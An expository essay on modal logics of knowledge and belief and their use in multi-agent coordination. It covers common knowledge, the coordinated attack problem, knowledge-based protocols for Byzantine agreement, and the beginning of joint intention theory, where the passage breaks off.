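# What agents must know about one another to agree and act together: modal logics of knowledge and belief in multi-agent coordination

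## How modal logic describes what a group knows

Epistemic logic is the branch of modal logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Ordinary modal logic adds operators for "necessarily" and "possibly" to the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Epistemic logic replaces these operators with "agent i knows that" and "agent i believes that". The new operators can be nested, so a formula can state what one agent knows about another's knowledge. This makes the logic useful wherever several agents must decide something together. The agents may be people, firms, robots or the processors of a computer network.

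Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, must each decide whether to act on a joint plan that succeeds only if both act and outside conditions are good. If the plan succeeds, each gains 1. An agent who acts alone or in bad conditions loses 3, and an agent who declines gets 0. Neither sees the other's decision before starting, so Ann may begin her part and find that she is acting alone. If she gives probability p to success, her expected payoff from acting is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 3/4. Even if Ann knows that conditions are good, she still has to consider whether Bob will act, which depends on what he knows about the conditions and about her.

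The tools for describing such a situation are fairly recent. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) traces the formal study of knowledge to Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1950s and to the first book on it, Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The economist Robert Aumann gave his own mathematical definition in 1976, but Morris Friedell had already treated the idea mathematically in a 1967 technical report. *Common Knowledge and Agreement Theorems* (Pacuit, 2012) notes that it is not widely known who defined common knowledge.

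### Possible worlds

Modal logic represents information by the possibilities it rules out. A possible world is one complete way things might be, and an agent knows a statement when it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. If Ann has looked outside and seen good conditions, her information rules out every world with bad conditions. Worlds of both kinds remain open to Bob if he has not looked.

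A Kripke structure, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, makes this exact. It consists of a set of worlds, a list of the basic statements that are true at each world, and for each agent i an accessibility relation. The relation links world s to world t when agent i, in s, considers t possible. "And" and "not" work as usual. The clause for knowledge is:

K_i φ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every world that agent i considers possible in s.

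Belief is defined in the same way as knowledge, but with its own relation between worlds. B_i φ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every world compatible with what agent i believes at s.

Let g stand for "conditions are good", and a and b for Ann and Bob. Then K_a g means that Ann knows conditions are good, and K_a K_b g means that Ann knows Bob knows it. The formula K_b(K_a g ∨ K_a ¬g) means that Bob knows Ann knows *whether* conditions are good. It can be true even when Bob doesn't know whether they are, for instance when he knows only that Ann has a window.

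### What the axioms assume about an agent

Different conditions on the accessibility relation produce different logics, and each condition corresponds to an axiom. The table lists the axioms that matter here. In the logic of belief, B_i replaces K_i throughout.

| Axiom | Formula | Assumption about the agent | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (distribution) | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ → ψ)) → K_i ψ | It knows whatever follows from what it knows | None |
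| T (truth) | K_i φ → φ | It knows only truths | Every world has a link to itself |
| D (consistency) | ¬B_i(false) | It does not believe a contradiction | Every world has a link to some world |
| 4 (positive introspection) | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | When it knows something, it knows that it does | If s leads to t and t to u, then s leads to u |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | When it does not know something, it knows that it does not | If s leads to both t and u, then t leads to u |

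The logic S5 consists of the axioms K, T, 4 and 5, plus a rule that every agent knows every logically valid formula. KD45 replaces T with the weaker D. Sergot (2008), in *Epistemic Logic and ‘Common Knowledge’*, describes S5 as the usual logic of rational knowledge and KD45 as the usual logic of belief.

Under S5, each agent's relation divides the worlds into separate cells, and the agent can tell two worlds apart exactly when they are in different cells. Economists tend to work directly with this division, which they call an information partition, and Fagin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to working with the relation.

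Under KD45, the actual world may not be among the worlds an agent considers possible. Suppose conditions are bad but Bob trusts a forecast of good conditions. Conditions are good in every world that fits his beliefs, so B_b g is true although g is false. Bob may also believe that he knows g. His beliefs are consistent and he has access to them, but they are wrong. An agent who acts on this false belief loses 3.

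Philosophers have objected to both introspection axioms as claims about knowledge, and the chapter *Epistemic Logic* in the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* gives an argument against each. The argument against axiom 5 involves someone with misleading evidence that a true statement p is false. She thinks she knows that p is false, but she doesn't, because p is true. So she does not know that she lacks this knowledge. The argument against axiom 4 uses the view, held by some philosophers, that an agent knows p only if she could not easily have been wrong about it, meaning that p is true in all worlds similar enough to the actual one. Similarity is not transitive, so p can be true in all of those worlds but false in a world similar enough to one of them. The agent can then know p without knowing that she knows it.

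These are good objections to S5 as an account of the everyday word "know". They have less force against using S5 for coordination problems, where K_i φ usually means that φ follows from agent i's information. Fagin and colleagues take this view. They do not think there is a single true notion of knowledge, and they show that whenever information alone determines what an agent considers possible, the relation has the cell structure of S5. The case of misleading evidence then belongs to the logic of belief.

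Axiom K is harder to avoid, because it holds in every Kripke structure, whatever the properties of the accessibility relation. The theory's agents are "logically omniscient", meaning that they have drawn every consequence of their information without taking any time or effort. Real agents fall short of this. One can read the operator as implicit knowledge, which covers everything that follows from an agent's information whether or not the agent has worked it out, but an agent can hardly act on a consequence it has not drawn.

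### From one agent to a group

Three operators describe the knowledge of a group.

E φ, "everyone knows φ", is true when K_i φ is true for each member i. It does not specify what the members know about one another. For example, Ann and Bob may each have looked out of a window and seen good conditions while supposing that the other was asleep.

D φ, "it is distributed knowledge that φ", is true when the members would know φ if they pooled all their information. Suppose g, "conditions are good", is true exactly when the road is open and the river is low. Ann has checked only the road and found it open, and Bob has checked only the river and found it low. Neither knows g, but D g is true. Formally, D φ is true when φ is true in every world that all the members consider possible, because pooling rules out any world that at least one member can exclude.

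C φ, "it is common knowledge that φ", is true when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. With EE φ for the second level and E^k φ for the k-th, the definition is an infinite conjunction:

C φ = E φ ∧ EE φ ∧ EEE φ ∧ …

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange these states in a hierarchy. Common knowledge implies every E^k, each E^k implies the one below it, E implies D, and D implies that the fact is true. The levels are equivalent if all the processors of a computer work from one shared memory and know exactly what it contains, because whatever one of them knows is then common knowledge. When each agent has its own memory and they communicate by messages, the group can have one level of knowledge without having the stronger ones.

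Kripke structures make it possible to evaluate common knowledge without checking an infinite list of conditions one at a time. A world is reachable if one can get to it from the actual world in one or more steps, where each step goes from a world to one that some member of the group considers possible there. Fagin and colleagues prove that E^k φ is true exactly when φ is true at every world reachable in k steps, and that C φ is true exactly when φ is true at every reachable world, so a single reachable world where φ is false rules out common knowledge of φ.

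### A model with four worlds

Suppose that Ann can see the conditions and Bob cannot. If conditions are bad, Ann sends nothing. If they are good, she sends Bob a message, and if it reaches him he sends back one acknowledgement. Either message may go astray, and nobody sends anything more. Four worlds are possible:

| World | Conditions | What happens | Worlds Ann considers possible | Worlds Bob considers possible |
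|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | bad | Ann sends nothing | v | v, w0 |
| w0 | good | Ann's message goes astray | w0, w1 | v, w0 |
| w1 | good | Ann's message arrives, Bob's reply goes astray | w0, w1 | w1, w2 |
| w2 | good | Both messages arrive | w2 | w1, w2 |

Bob cannot tell v from w0, because in both he hears nothing. Ann cannot tell w0 from w1, because in both she sends her message and gets no reply. Bob cannot tell w1 from w2, because he never learns whether his reply arrived. The worlds form a chain:

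v —Bob— w0 —Ann— w1 —Bob— w2

Let w2, where everything has gone well, be the actual world. The truth of each formula at each world is then as follows.

| World | g | K_a g | K_b g | D g | E g | EE g | EEE g | C g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| w0 | true | true | false | true | false | false | false | false |
| w1 | true | true | true | true | true | false | false | false |
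| w2 | true | true | true | true | true | true | false | false |

Ann knows g at w0, w1 and w2, since conditions are good in every world she considers possible there. Bob knows g only at w1 and w2, because at v and w0 he cannot exclude v. So E g is true at w1 and w2. Distributed knowledge adds nothing to what Ann knows about the conditions, but by pooling their knowledge the pair could identify exactly which world they are in, because at every world, that world is the only one that both consider possible.

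EE g is true at a world exactly when E g is true at every world that either agent considers possible there. At w2, Ann considers only w2 possible and Bob considers w1 and w2 possible. E g is true at both worlds, so EE g is true at w2. EE g is false at w1 because Ann considers w0 possible there, and at w0 Bob does not know that conditions are good.

That failure at w1 makes EEE g false at w2, because Bob, at w2, considers w1 possible. Three steps lead from w2 to the bad world, v. At w2, Bob thinks his reply may have been lost, as in w1. At w1, Ann thinks her message may have been lost, as in w0. At w0, Bob thinks conditions may be bad, as in v. At w2 conditions are good, both agents know it, and both know that both know it, but it is not common knowledge. Both have ruled out v, but it must stay in the model because Bob cannot rule out that Ann cannot rule out that he still considers v possible.

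Further acknowledgements would lengthen the chain, but v would still be at its end. Halpern and Moses observe that each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. They use this to explain the coordinated attack puzzle, in which two generals who can communicate only by an unreliable messenger can never coordinate an attack.

Such chains can be very long. In a puzzle that Pacuit discusses, two players each have one of two consecutive whole numbers written on their forehead, and each sees only the other's number. Say the numbers are 2 and 3. Both players know that both numbers are below 1,000. But the player with the 2 sees a 3 and considers it possible that her own number is 4, in which case the other player would consider it possible that his is 5, and so on upwards. The highest number considered possible rises by one at each step, so "everyone knows that everyone knows ...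 that both numbers are below 1,000" is true for 996 levels and false at the 997th. No real player would reason that far, and the missing level may not matter to anyone. The logic does not settle whether it does, but it distinguishes the cases, so one can ask which of them a given action requires.

### Common knowledge as a fixed point

Common knowledge also has a finite definition. In every Kripke structure the following equivalence holds:

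C φ ↔ E(φ ∧ C φ)

A fact is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. This condition refers to common knowledge itself, so we can treat it as an equation to solve, X = E(φ ∧ X), where φ is the fact and E means "everyone knows". A solution is called a fixed point because substituting it for X on the right-hand side gives it back unchanged. The equation may have several solutions. For S5 knowledge, a contradiction is always one, since nobody knows a contradiction. Common knowledge is the greatest solution, the one that is true at the most worlds.

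In the four-world model, one can compute where C g is true by starting with all the worlds and repeatedly applying E(g ∧ X). The first round leaves w1 and w2, the worlds where E g is true. The second leaves only w2, and the third leaves no worlds. Further rounds change nothing, so C g is not true in any world.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), this definition and the infinite conjunction are equivalent for agents who satisfy the S5 axioms. The logician Jon Barwise, who worked out the fixed-point account in the 1980s, nevertheless held that the fixed-point account was more general. Its practical advantage is that it shows how anyone could acquire common knowledge without working through infinitely many steps. Pacuit states the condition in terms of self-evident events, which cannot happen without everyone knowing that they have happened. A fact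 is common knowledge exactly when a self-evident event that guarantees it has occurred. Aumann's own example was a couple whom all the players had met together at an intimate party.

A public announcement is the standard example of how a group gains common knowledge. Suppose that, instead of the messages, someone tells Ann and Bob together that conditions are good, and each sees the other listening. If it is also common knowledge that they both consider the speaker reliable, the announcement removes the link between w0 and v. No chain of doubts then leads to a world with bad conditions, so Ann and Bob gain every level of knowledge at once.

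The muddy children puzzle shows that a public announcement can change what a group knows even when everyone already knows the fact announced. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that she herself is muddy. If the children are truthful and reason perfectly, all of them answer no to the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy ones answer yes to the k-th. With two muddy children, each sees the other's mud and so already knows that at least one child is muddy. But neither knows that the other knows this, because each thinks she may be clean, in which case the other would see no mud. After the announcement, each can reason that if she were clean, the other would have answered yes to the first question.

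Halpern and Moses show that when k children are muddy, "at least one child is muddy" holds at level E^(k−1) before the father speaks, but not at E^k. The muddy children need E^k to work out the answer. If the father had told each child privately, it would not have helped. A finite level is enough in this puzzle, though it rises with the number of muddy children.

Replacing K_i with B_i in the same unending pattern gives common belief, which older work on teams calls mutual belief. The reachability test still applies, but a group can commonly believe something false, because a believer may have excluded the actual world. If Ann and Bob hear a forecast together that wrongly predicts good conditions, and both trust it, they may commonly believe that conditions are good. Lewis's analysis concerned reasons for belief, and he later called "common knowledge" an unfortunate term because nothing in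 his account ensured that it would be knowledge or even true.

### Knowledge that changes over time

A Kripke structure describes what agents know at a single moment. To model agents who send messages, wait and act over time, Halpern and Moses take the possible worlds from the possible histories of a system. A run is a complete description of one history from time 0 onwards, and a point is a run together with a time. The system is the set of all runs that could occur, given how the agents behave and what may go wrong.

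At each point every agent has a local state, which is all the information it has to act on at that moment. Knowledge then needs no separate relation:

Agent i knows φ at a point if and only if φ is true at every point of the system where agent i has the same local state.

The relation of having the same local state divides points into cells, so the S5 axioms follow from the definition, without any assumption about the agent's ability to reflect on its own knowledge. The modeller chooses what the local state includes. An agent whose local state includes everything it has observed never forgets. If the state includes only the current contents of a limited memory, two different pasts can lead to the same state, and the agent may lose knowledge it once had.

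The four worlds now become four runs. We assume that both agents have accurate clocks, that Ann observes the conditions and sends her message at time 0, and that any message that arrives takes one unit of time. In the run where both messages arrive, only Ann knows g at time 0. At time 1 Bob has the message, so E g is true. EE g is still false, because Ann's local state is the same as it would be if her message had been lost. At time 2 Bob's reply reaches Ann and EE g becomes true. EEE g never becomes true in this run.

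Local states also tie knowledge to action. A protocol specifies what an agent does in each local state. If the protocol involves no randomness, the agent does the same thing at every point where its local state is the same. Bob's local state is the same whether his reply arrives or is lost, so if he acts in the run where it arrives, he also acts in the run where it is lost.

Anything true at every point of the system is common knowledge, including the protocol. The model of Ann and Bob therefore assumes they have common knowledge of who sends what, which messages may get lost, and the fact that Ann is silent only in bad conditions. If Bob were unsure whether Ann follows these rules, the model would need additional runs, in which she does not, and these would add more chains of doubt.

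### Three meanings of "agreement"

Writers in this field use "agree" for three different things.

Agents may agree in the sense of holding the same opinion, as Ann and Bob do if both give g the probability 0.9. In his agreement theorem, Aumann proved that, under certain assumptions, agents cannot hold different opinions if those opinions are common knowledge.

Some plans go ahead only with unanimous acceptance, meaning that every member says yes. The members can all accept without holding the same opinion. If Ann gives success a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.95, Ann expects to gain 0.2 and Bob 0.8, so both have reason to accept. Sharing an opinion about g is also not enough to secure acceptance. Both may give g a probability of 0.9 while each thinks the other is as likely to stay at home as to act. If they treat g and the other's action as independent, each gives success a probability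 of 0.45, expects to lose 1.2 by acting, and declines.

Agents may also act together, each doing its part. Halpern and Moses treat reaching agreement in this sense, as an action that all members of a group perform simultaneously, and connect it with common knowledge. Ann and Bob can both accept and still fail to act together if one of them loses confidence between saying yes and starting. Agents can also act together by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple who lose each other in a department store and happen to choose the same floor without having thought the problem through. The couple have coordinated, but Lewis would not count their choice as a convention, because neither chose that floor expecting the other to choose it too.

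## The view that acting together requires common knowledge

The classical answer, from Halpern and Moses, is that if a plan guarantees that its members all act at the same moment or not at all, then whenever they act, they have common knowledge that they are acting. The claim covers only plans with this guarantee. People can still act together by luck without common knowledge, as the couple in the department store did.

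### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They start without any plan of attack, and neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to make the trip and may get lost or be captured. On this particular night, he gets through every time. The question is how long the generals will need to coordinate an attack.

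The two generals will never manage to coordinate their attack. General A can propose attacking at dawn and General B can acknowledge the message but, as with Ann and Bob, whoever sent the latest message does not know whether it arrived. The other general may be waiting for that message before he attacks, so the sender needs an acknowledgement in turn, and the same is true of every later message.

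That disposes of acknowledgements, but the generals might have a cleverer scheme, such as sending a hundred messengers at once. Yemini and Cohen proved in 1979 that no scheme works. The proof uses induction on the number of messages delivered by the time of the attack, and it assumes the following:

- Each general follows fixed rules, so what he does depends only on what he has seen and on the time on his clock.
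- If no message arrives, neither general attacks.
- The protocol is correct, meaning that whenever one general attacks, the other attacks at the same moment.
- Any message may go astray, whatever else happens.

By assumption, the generals do not attack if no message arrives. Now suppose they do not attack in any run where at most k messages arrive, and consider a run in which k + 1 messages arrive and they do attack. Say B received the last message. Compare this with a second run that is the same until that delivery, but in which this message and all later ones are lost. A receives the same messages at the same times in both runs, so he also attacks in the second. Since the protocol is correct, B attacks with him. But at most k messages arrive in the second run, so this contradicts the supposition. The generals therefore never attack, however many messages arrive. Sending a hundred messengers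 makes it more likely that one gets through, but the proof still holds because all hundred may fail.

Halpern and Moses explain the result by proving that, under any correct protocol, the generals have common knowledge of the attack when they attack. They also prove that where messages may always fail, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without them. Generals with a shared clock, for example, have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they would have had it without a messenger. Without messages the generals do not attack, so they have no common knowledge of an attack. Messages therefore cannot produce that common knowledge, and under any correct protocol the generals never attack.

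The muddy children needed only a finite level of "everyone knows that everyone knows". No finite level is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack, even though they can reach any finite level if enough messages get through.

### What an agent must know in order to act

In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) derives the need for common knowledge from a simpler principle about single agents, which he calls Knowledge of Preconditions. A precondition of an agent's action is a fact that holds at every point of the system where the agent performs the action. The principle is that if a fact is a precondition of an agent's action, then so is the agent's knowledge of that fact.

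One of his examples is a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank when she visits, so it refuses her. The bank's rule concerns only the balance, not what the machine knows. But the disconnected machine cannot tell Alice from a customer with an empty account, so if it paid her, it would also pay that customer.

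The theorem needs one assumption about the action. Moses calls an action conscious if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. The theorem is then:

If α is a conscious action of agent i, and ψ is a precondition of α, then K_i ψ is also a precondition of α.

To prove it, take any point where agent i performs α, and any other point where i has the same local state. Because the action is conscious, i performs α at the second point too. Because ψ is a precondition of α, ψ is true there. So ψ is true at every point that i cannot tell apart from the first, which is the definition of K_i ψ.

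In this framework, a "conscious" action does not require awareness, and even a lamp's switch, when off, counts as knowing that the lamp is dark. The assumption excludes actions that depend partly on something outside the agent. Suppose Bob's way out is through an automatic gate that opens only in good conditions, and he tries it every morning without looking at the weather. Good conditions are then a precondition of his leaving, but he can leave without having known beforehand that conditions were good. The theorem does not apply to his leaving because his local state determines only whether he tries the gate, which he can do in any conditions.

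The theorem holds for every kind of network and every assumption about timing, but what an agent knows depends heavily on both. Moses illustrates this with four agents in a row who each hold a number. Agent 1 may print only the largest number. It holds 75 and receives a message that agent 2 has 100. If agent 3 might hold 150, agent 1 does not know the maximum and must not print. But if each agent, starting with agent 4, passes on the larger of its own number and the number it received, agent 1 learns from the same message that 100 is the maximum. If messages take one unit of time and agents pass on only numbers larger than any they have already sent, agent 1 can also conclude from silence by time 3 that no larger number is on its way.

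### From knowledge to common knowledge

Two actions are necessarily simultaneous when each is a precondition of the other. Suppose that Ann and Bob each act on the joint plan only if the other acts at the same moment, that Ann acts only if conditions are good (g), and that both actions are conscious. Common knowledge then follows in a few steps.

1. Whenever Bob acts, Ann acts, so whatever must be true when Ann acts is also true when Bob acts. The two actions therefore have the same preconditions, and g is a precondition of both.
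2. By the theorem, K_a g is a precondition of Ann's action and K_b g of Bob's. Since the actions share their preconditions, both facts must hold whenever either agent acts.
3. Applying the theorem to these two facts makes K_a K_b g and K_b K_a g preconditions as well, again of both actions.
4. Each further application puts one more "Ann knows" or "Bob knows" in front of every formula obtained so far. By induction, every finite string of this kind is a precondition, and together the strings amount to C g.

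Moses proves this for any number of agents and any precondition of any one of the actions. A quicker argument uses the reachability test. If Ann and Bob both act at a given point, Ann also acts at every point she cannot tell apart from it, so Bob does too. The same holds with the names exchanged. Both therefore act at every point reachable by any number of such steps. All preconditions of their actions are true at all these points, so they are common knowledge.

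In the firing squad problem, a direct application, a group of agents must all fire at the same moment, but only after at least one has received a "go" message from outside. "Firing" may stand for changing every copy of a database at once, or for releasing an announcement at several sites. In the simple version, no agent ever fails. Because a "go" message is a precondition of firing, its arrival must be common knowledge before anyone fires. This common knowledge is also sufficient, because a fact becomes common knowledge to all members of the group at the same moment. If each agent fires as soon as the arrival of a "go" message is common knowledge, they all fire together, and no correct protocol could have them fire earlier.

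Whether they ever fire depends on the network. Suppose the agents share a clock, every message arrives within a known time ε, and the agent that receives the "go" at time m immediately tells the others that it arrived at m. At m + ε it is common knowledge that a "go" has arrived, so they can all fire then, even if some received the message earlier. If the agents can communicate only through the generals' messenger, they never fire.

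Suppose Ann and Bob's plan is that neither ever accepts unless the other accepts at the same moment, and that neither accepts in bad conditions. Since C g is false in every world of the four-world model, neither can ever accept. In w2, they each forgo a gain of 1 even though both messages arrive. A public announcement that conditions were good would have let them both accept at an agreed moment.

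The requirement covers every precondition, including private ones. If Ann never accepts without first checking that her van has fuel, then when they accept, it must be common knowledge that she has checked. The difficult part is getting common knowledge that both are accepting. Once they have that, they also have common knowledge that Ann has checked, because the protocol is itself common knowledge in these models.

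The theorem applies to acceptances only if they depend on each other in this way. If a plan goes ahead only when everyone says yes, and saying yes commits nobody until then, Ann can safely say yes whether or not Bob does, so his acceptance is not a precondition of hers. The problem then arises when they carry out the plan, if one of them might start without the other.

### Actions in a fixed order

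Many joint plans require only that people act in the right order. Say that Ann unlocks a gate, but only if the road was open at dawn; Bob drives through only after she has unlocked it; and Carol locks up only after Bob has gone through. Moses proves a companion theorem for such cases. Let ψ be a precondition of the first action that stays true once it is true, such as "the road was open at dawn". If the actions are conscious and each agent remembers having acted, then the third agent must know that the second knows that the first knows ψ:

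K_3 K_2 K_1 ψ

When the j-th agent acts, K_j K_(j−1) … K_1 ψ must hold. The derivation again applies the single-agent theorem repeatedly. Ann must know ψ to act, and she still knows it later because she remembers having acted. Bob acts only after Ann has acted, so K_1 ψ is a precondition of his action and he must know it, which gives K_2 K_1 ψ. Carol acts only after Bob, so she must know this in turn, which gives K_3 K_2 K_1 ψ.

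This requirement is finite, and one message from Ann to Bob and another from Bob to Carol can meet it, even if either message might have been lost. Chandy and Misra showed in 1986 that when messages can take any length of time to arrive, agents can learn a new fact in this nested way only through a chain of messages that passes through them in order.

Nested knowledge is necessary for ordered action but may not be sufficient. For example, if Bob hears from Ann, tells Carol, and then stops for breakfast before driving, Carol will have the nested knowledge before Bob has gone through. Nested knowledge is also sufficient if everyone acts as soon as it allows.

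In the four-world model, K_b K_a g is true as soon as Ann's message arrives, in w1. So if the plan were only that Bob must not act before Ann, he could act then without sending a reply. A fixed order keeps later agents from acting too early, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they act at all, so an earlier agent may end up acting alone. In w0, Ann's message is lost, and if she has already acted, she has acted alone and loses 3.

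### Agreement among processors that may fail

The theory has been used in practice mostly in fault-tolerant computing. In simultaneous Byzantine agreement, n processors each start with a preferred value, 0 or 1, and at most t of them may be faulty. The working processors must all decide on the same value in the same round of communication, and at least one processor must have preferred that value. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, mentions the fair release of stock-market information and the control of an aeroplane's moving parts as applications.

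Unlike the generals, these processors share a clock, and messages between working processors always arrive, so they can attain common knowledge. In *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, Moses and Tuttle (1987) used this to develop a general method for designing protocols. The problem allows each action only under a certain condition. For example, the processors may decide 0 only if some processor started with 0. Moses and Tuttle prove that when working processors perform a simultaneous action, it is common knowledge among them that its condition holds. They also prove that if every processor sends everything it has seen to all the others in every round, facts about the inputs and failures become common knowledge at least as early as under any other protocol. So the processors should exchange everything they have seen until it is common knowledge that some action's condition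 holds, and then perform that action.

The resulting protocols are optimal in all runs, meaning that the processors always act as soon as they could under any correct protocol, given the same inputs and failures. Earlier protocols for these problems took as long in every run as in the worst case.

A processor may not know whether it is faulty. Moses and Tuttle therefore replace "every working processor knows φ" with "every working processor knows that, if it is working, φ is true". Van der Meyden calls the resulting group state common belief. A faulty processor can be wrong in this state, but what the working processors commonly believe is true as long as at least one processor is working.

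The method also gives exact times. Suppose that up to t of n processors may fail, and only by crashing. A crashing processor may get its last messages to only some of the others before it stops sending. Even in a run where nothing fails, it takes at least t + 1 rounds, or n − 1 if that is smaller, for any starting value to become common knowledge. With ten processors, of which up to four may crash, this is five rounds. The delay arises because a processor that has heard from everyone must still allow for a crash that only some other processor noticed, and for what that processor might believe about the rest. Such doubts can persist as long as a new crash is possible in every round.

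Crashes that the group detects early can therefore speed up a decision. Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses showed this with a quantity they called waste. For each round k, they subtracted k from the number of crashes of which the processors have distributed knowledge after that round. The waste is the largest such difference in the run, or 0 if none is positive, and the processors can decide that many rounds earlier. Suppose that three of the ten crash in round 1 and the others notice, so the difference after that round is 3 − 1 = 2. Only one more crash is then possible, so at most one more round can cause confusion. If the waste in the run is 2, the decision comes after three rounds instead of five.

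Optimal protocols can demand a great deal of computation, because a processor has to work out whether something is common knowledge. Moses and Tuttle give an efficient test for the case where faulty processors only fail to send messages. If faulty processors may fail both to send and to receive, a processor cannot tell from a missing message which side was at fault. The test is then NP-hard, and no optimal protocol can be efficient unless P = NP. This is a practical form of the problem of logical omniscience, since a processor may have the information it needs but be unable to work out in time what follows from it.

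Researchers have recently looked for protocols that need fewer resources and make good use of less information. In *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025) start from a rule under which each agent decides 0 if it knows it is common knowledge that some agent started with 0, otherwise decides 1 if it knows the same about 1, and otherwise waits. They then calculate when these conditions hold in protocols where agents exchange only limited information. In the textbook protocol FloodSet, agents pass on only the set of values they have heard of and normally decide after t + 1 rounds. Alpturer and colleagues found that the agents can decide a round earlier when all but one of them may crash. They also designed a protocol in which agents send a numerical estimate of the waste instead of lists of crashed agents. It is never more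 than one round slower than Dwork and Moses's protocol, and its messages do not grow with the number of possible crashes.

Under the knowledge-based rule, a processor that discovers it is faulty decides at once. Van der Meyden found that when processors exchange only limited information, it may be better for the faulty one to carry on as if it were working, because that can keep information flowing to the others. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) describes tools that automate some of this analysis. They take a model of a protocol and its environment and determine whether the protocol meets a specification written in the logic of knowledge and time.

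### Which assumptions a critic can drop

Given its assumptions, the argument for common knowledge is a proof, so a critic has to reject an assumption. The most questionable one is that the plan must not fail in any possible run. If Ann acts alone in even one run, however improbable, Bob's action is no longer a precondition of hers, and the derivation cannot start. People routinely accept plans with some risk of failure. Suppose Ann's messages arrive 95% of the time. She acts whenever conditions are good, and Bob acts whenever he hears from her. Ann's expected payoff in good conditions is 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.8, and Bob is certain to gain 1 once he has the message. Both expect to gain from a plan that never gives them common knowledge. Halpern and Moses accept this point, noting that if messages are likely enough to arrive, a simple protocol can ensure that when one general attacks, the other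 very probably does too.

Agents' beliefs still matter when certainty is not required. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) gives a probabilistic counterpart of the single-agent theorem. If a condition holds with probability at least 1 − δε when an agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's degree of belief in it at that moment is at least 1 − ε. For example, with both numbers at 0.1, if the condition holds 99% of the time when the agent acts, the agent is at least 90% confident in it on at least 90% of those occasions. If the agent acted with less confidence more often than this, and its confidence matched the real odds, the condition would fail more than 1% of the time. The result covers one agent's belief in one fact. It is harder to settle what several agents must believe about one another, and in Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game even very many levels of knowledge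 do not lead to coordination.

A critic also has strong reason to drop the requirement that agents act simultaneously, because any uncertainty about timing prevents anything new from becoming common knowledge. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) match weaker kinds of coordination with weaker states of knowledge. If the generals need only attack within a time ε of each other, and every message arrives within ε, then A can send the order and attack at once, and B can attack on receiving it. This corresponds to ε-common knowledge, in which everyone comes to know, within an interval of length ε, both the fact and that this state holds. If messages are sure to arrive but have no time limit, the generals can still ensure that if one attacks, the other does so at some point.

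None of this helps the generals in Gray's original story, where messages may be lost for good. Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can then guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will even eventually attack, so the generals have to give up the guarantee itself. The proof about delivered messages still works, because the sender of the last message attacks whether or not it arrives.

Agents need much less than common knowledge when they must reach the same decision but can do so at different times. Moses describes a protocol for processors that must agree on 0 or 1. Roughly, a processor decides 0 when it knows that someone started with 0, and decides 1 when it knows that nobody knows of a 0. No other protocol decides at least as early in every run and earlier in some.

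There is less to gain from rejecting the assumption that local states determine actions. An agent that tosses a coin still satisfies it if the result becomes part of the agent's local state before it acts. Moses also notes that versions of the theorems exist for agents whose rules leave some choices open and for networks without common timing. The exceptions are arrangements like the automatic gate, where something outside the agent blocks the action unless a condition holds. An escrow agent does this for a joint plan by releasing two payments only when both have come in. The escrow agent then has to know that both parties have paid, but neither party has to know that the other has.

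In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) accepts that in simple models of coordinated attack the agents can coordinate only if they have common knowledge that they will. He thinks this makes the models wrong about cases in which it would be rational to coordinate, and he mainly blames their unstated assumption that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality. Without that assumption, a general has to consider that the other may not reason as the model prescribes, and attacking may then be the rational choice. But a general who may depart from the model's rules may also stay on his hill. Lederman's generals can reasonably attack, and may well do so together, but they have no guarantee of it. The theorem applies only to plans that guarantee a joint attack.

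## The view that a team needs common belief and a commitment to report

The theorems about common knowledge concern the moment when agents act, but a joint plan may take hours or months, and one member may learn along the way that it has already succeeded or can no longer succeed. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) built an account of teams around this problem, and it is now known as joint intention theory. On their account, the members of a team have a common belief that they all want the goal, and a member who discovers that they have reached it, or never will, is committed to letting the others know.

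### Why matching intentions do not make a convoy

Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following the same signs and rules, but they are not a team in the way that drivers in a convoy are. Suppose Ann leads a convoy and Bob follows her until he knows how to get home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and they have a common belief that they both intend this. Tuomela and Miller, and Grosz and Sidner, gave roughly this kind of account of joint intention in earlier work.

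Levesque and colleagues argue that these intentions are not enough to keep a convoy together. Ann may realise that she doesn't know where Bob lives. She can't rationally keep an intention she believes she cannot carry out, so she drops it, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off and leaving Bob behind, puzzled. Or Bob may realise that he now knows the way, and pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering what Ann will think.

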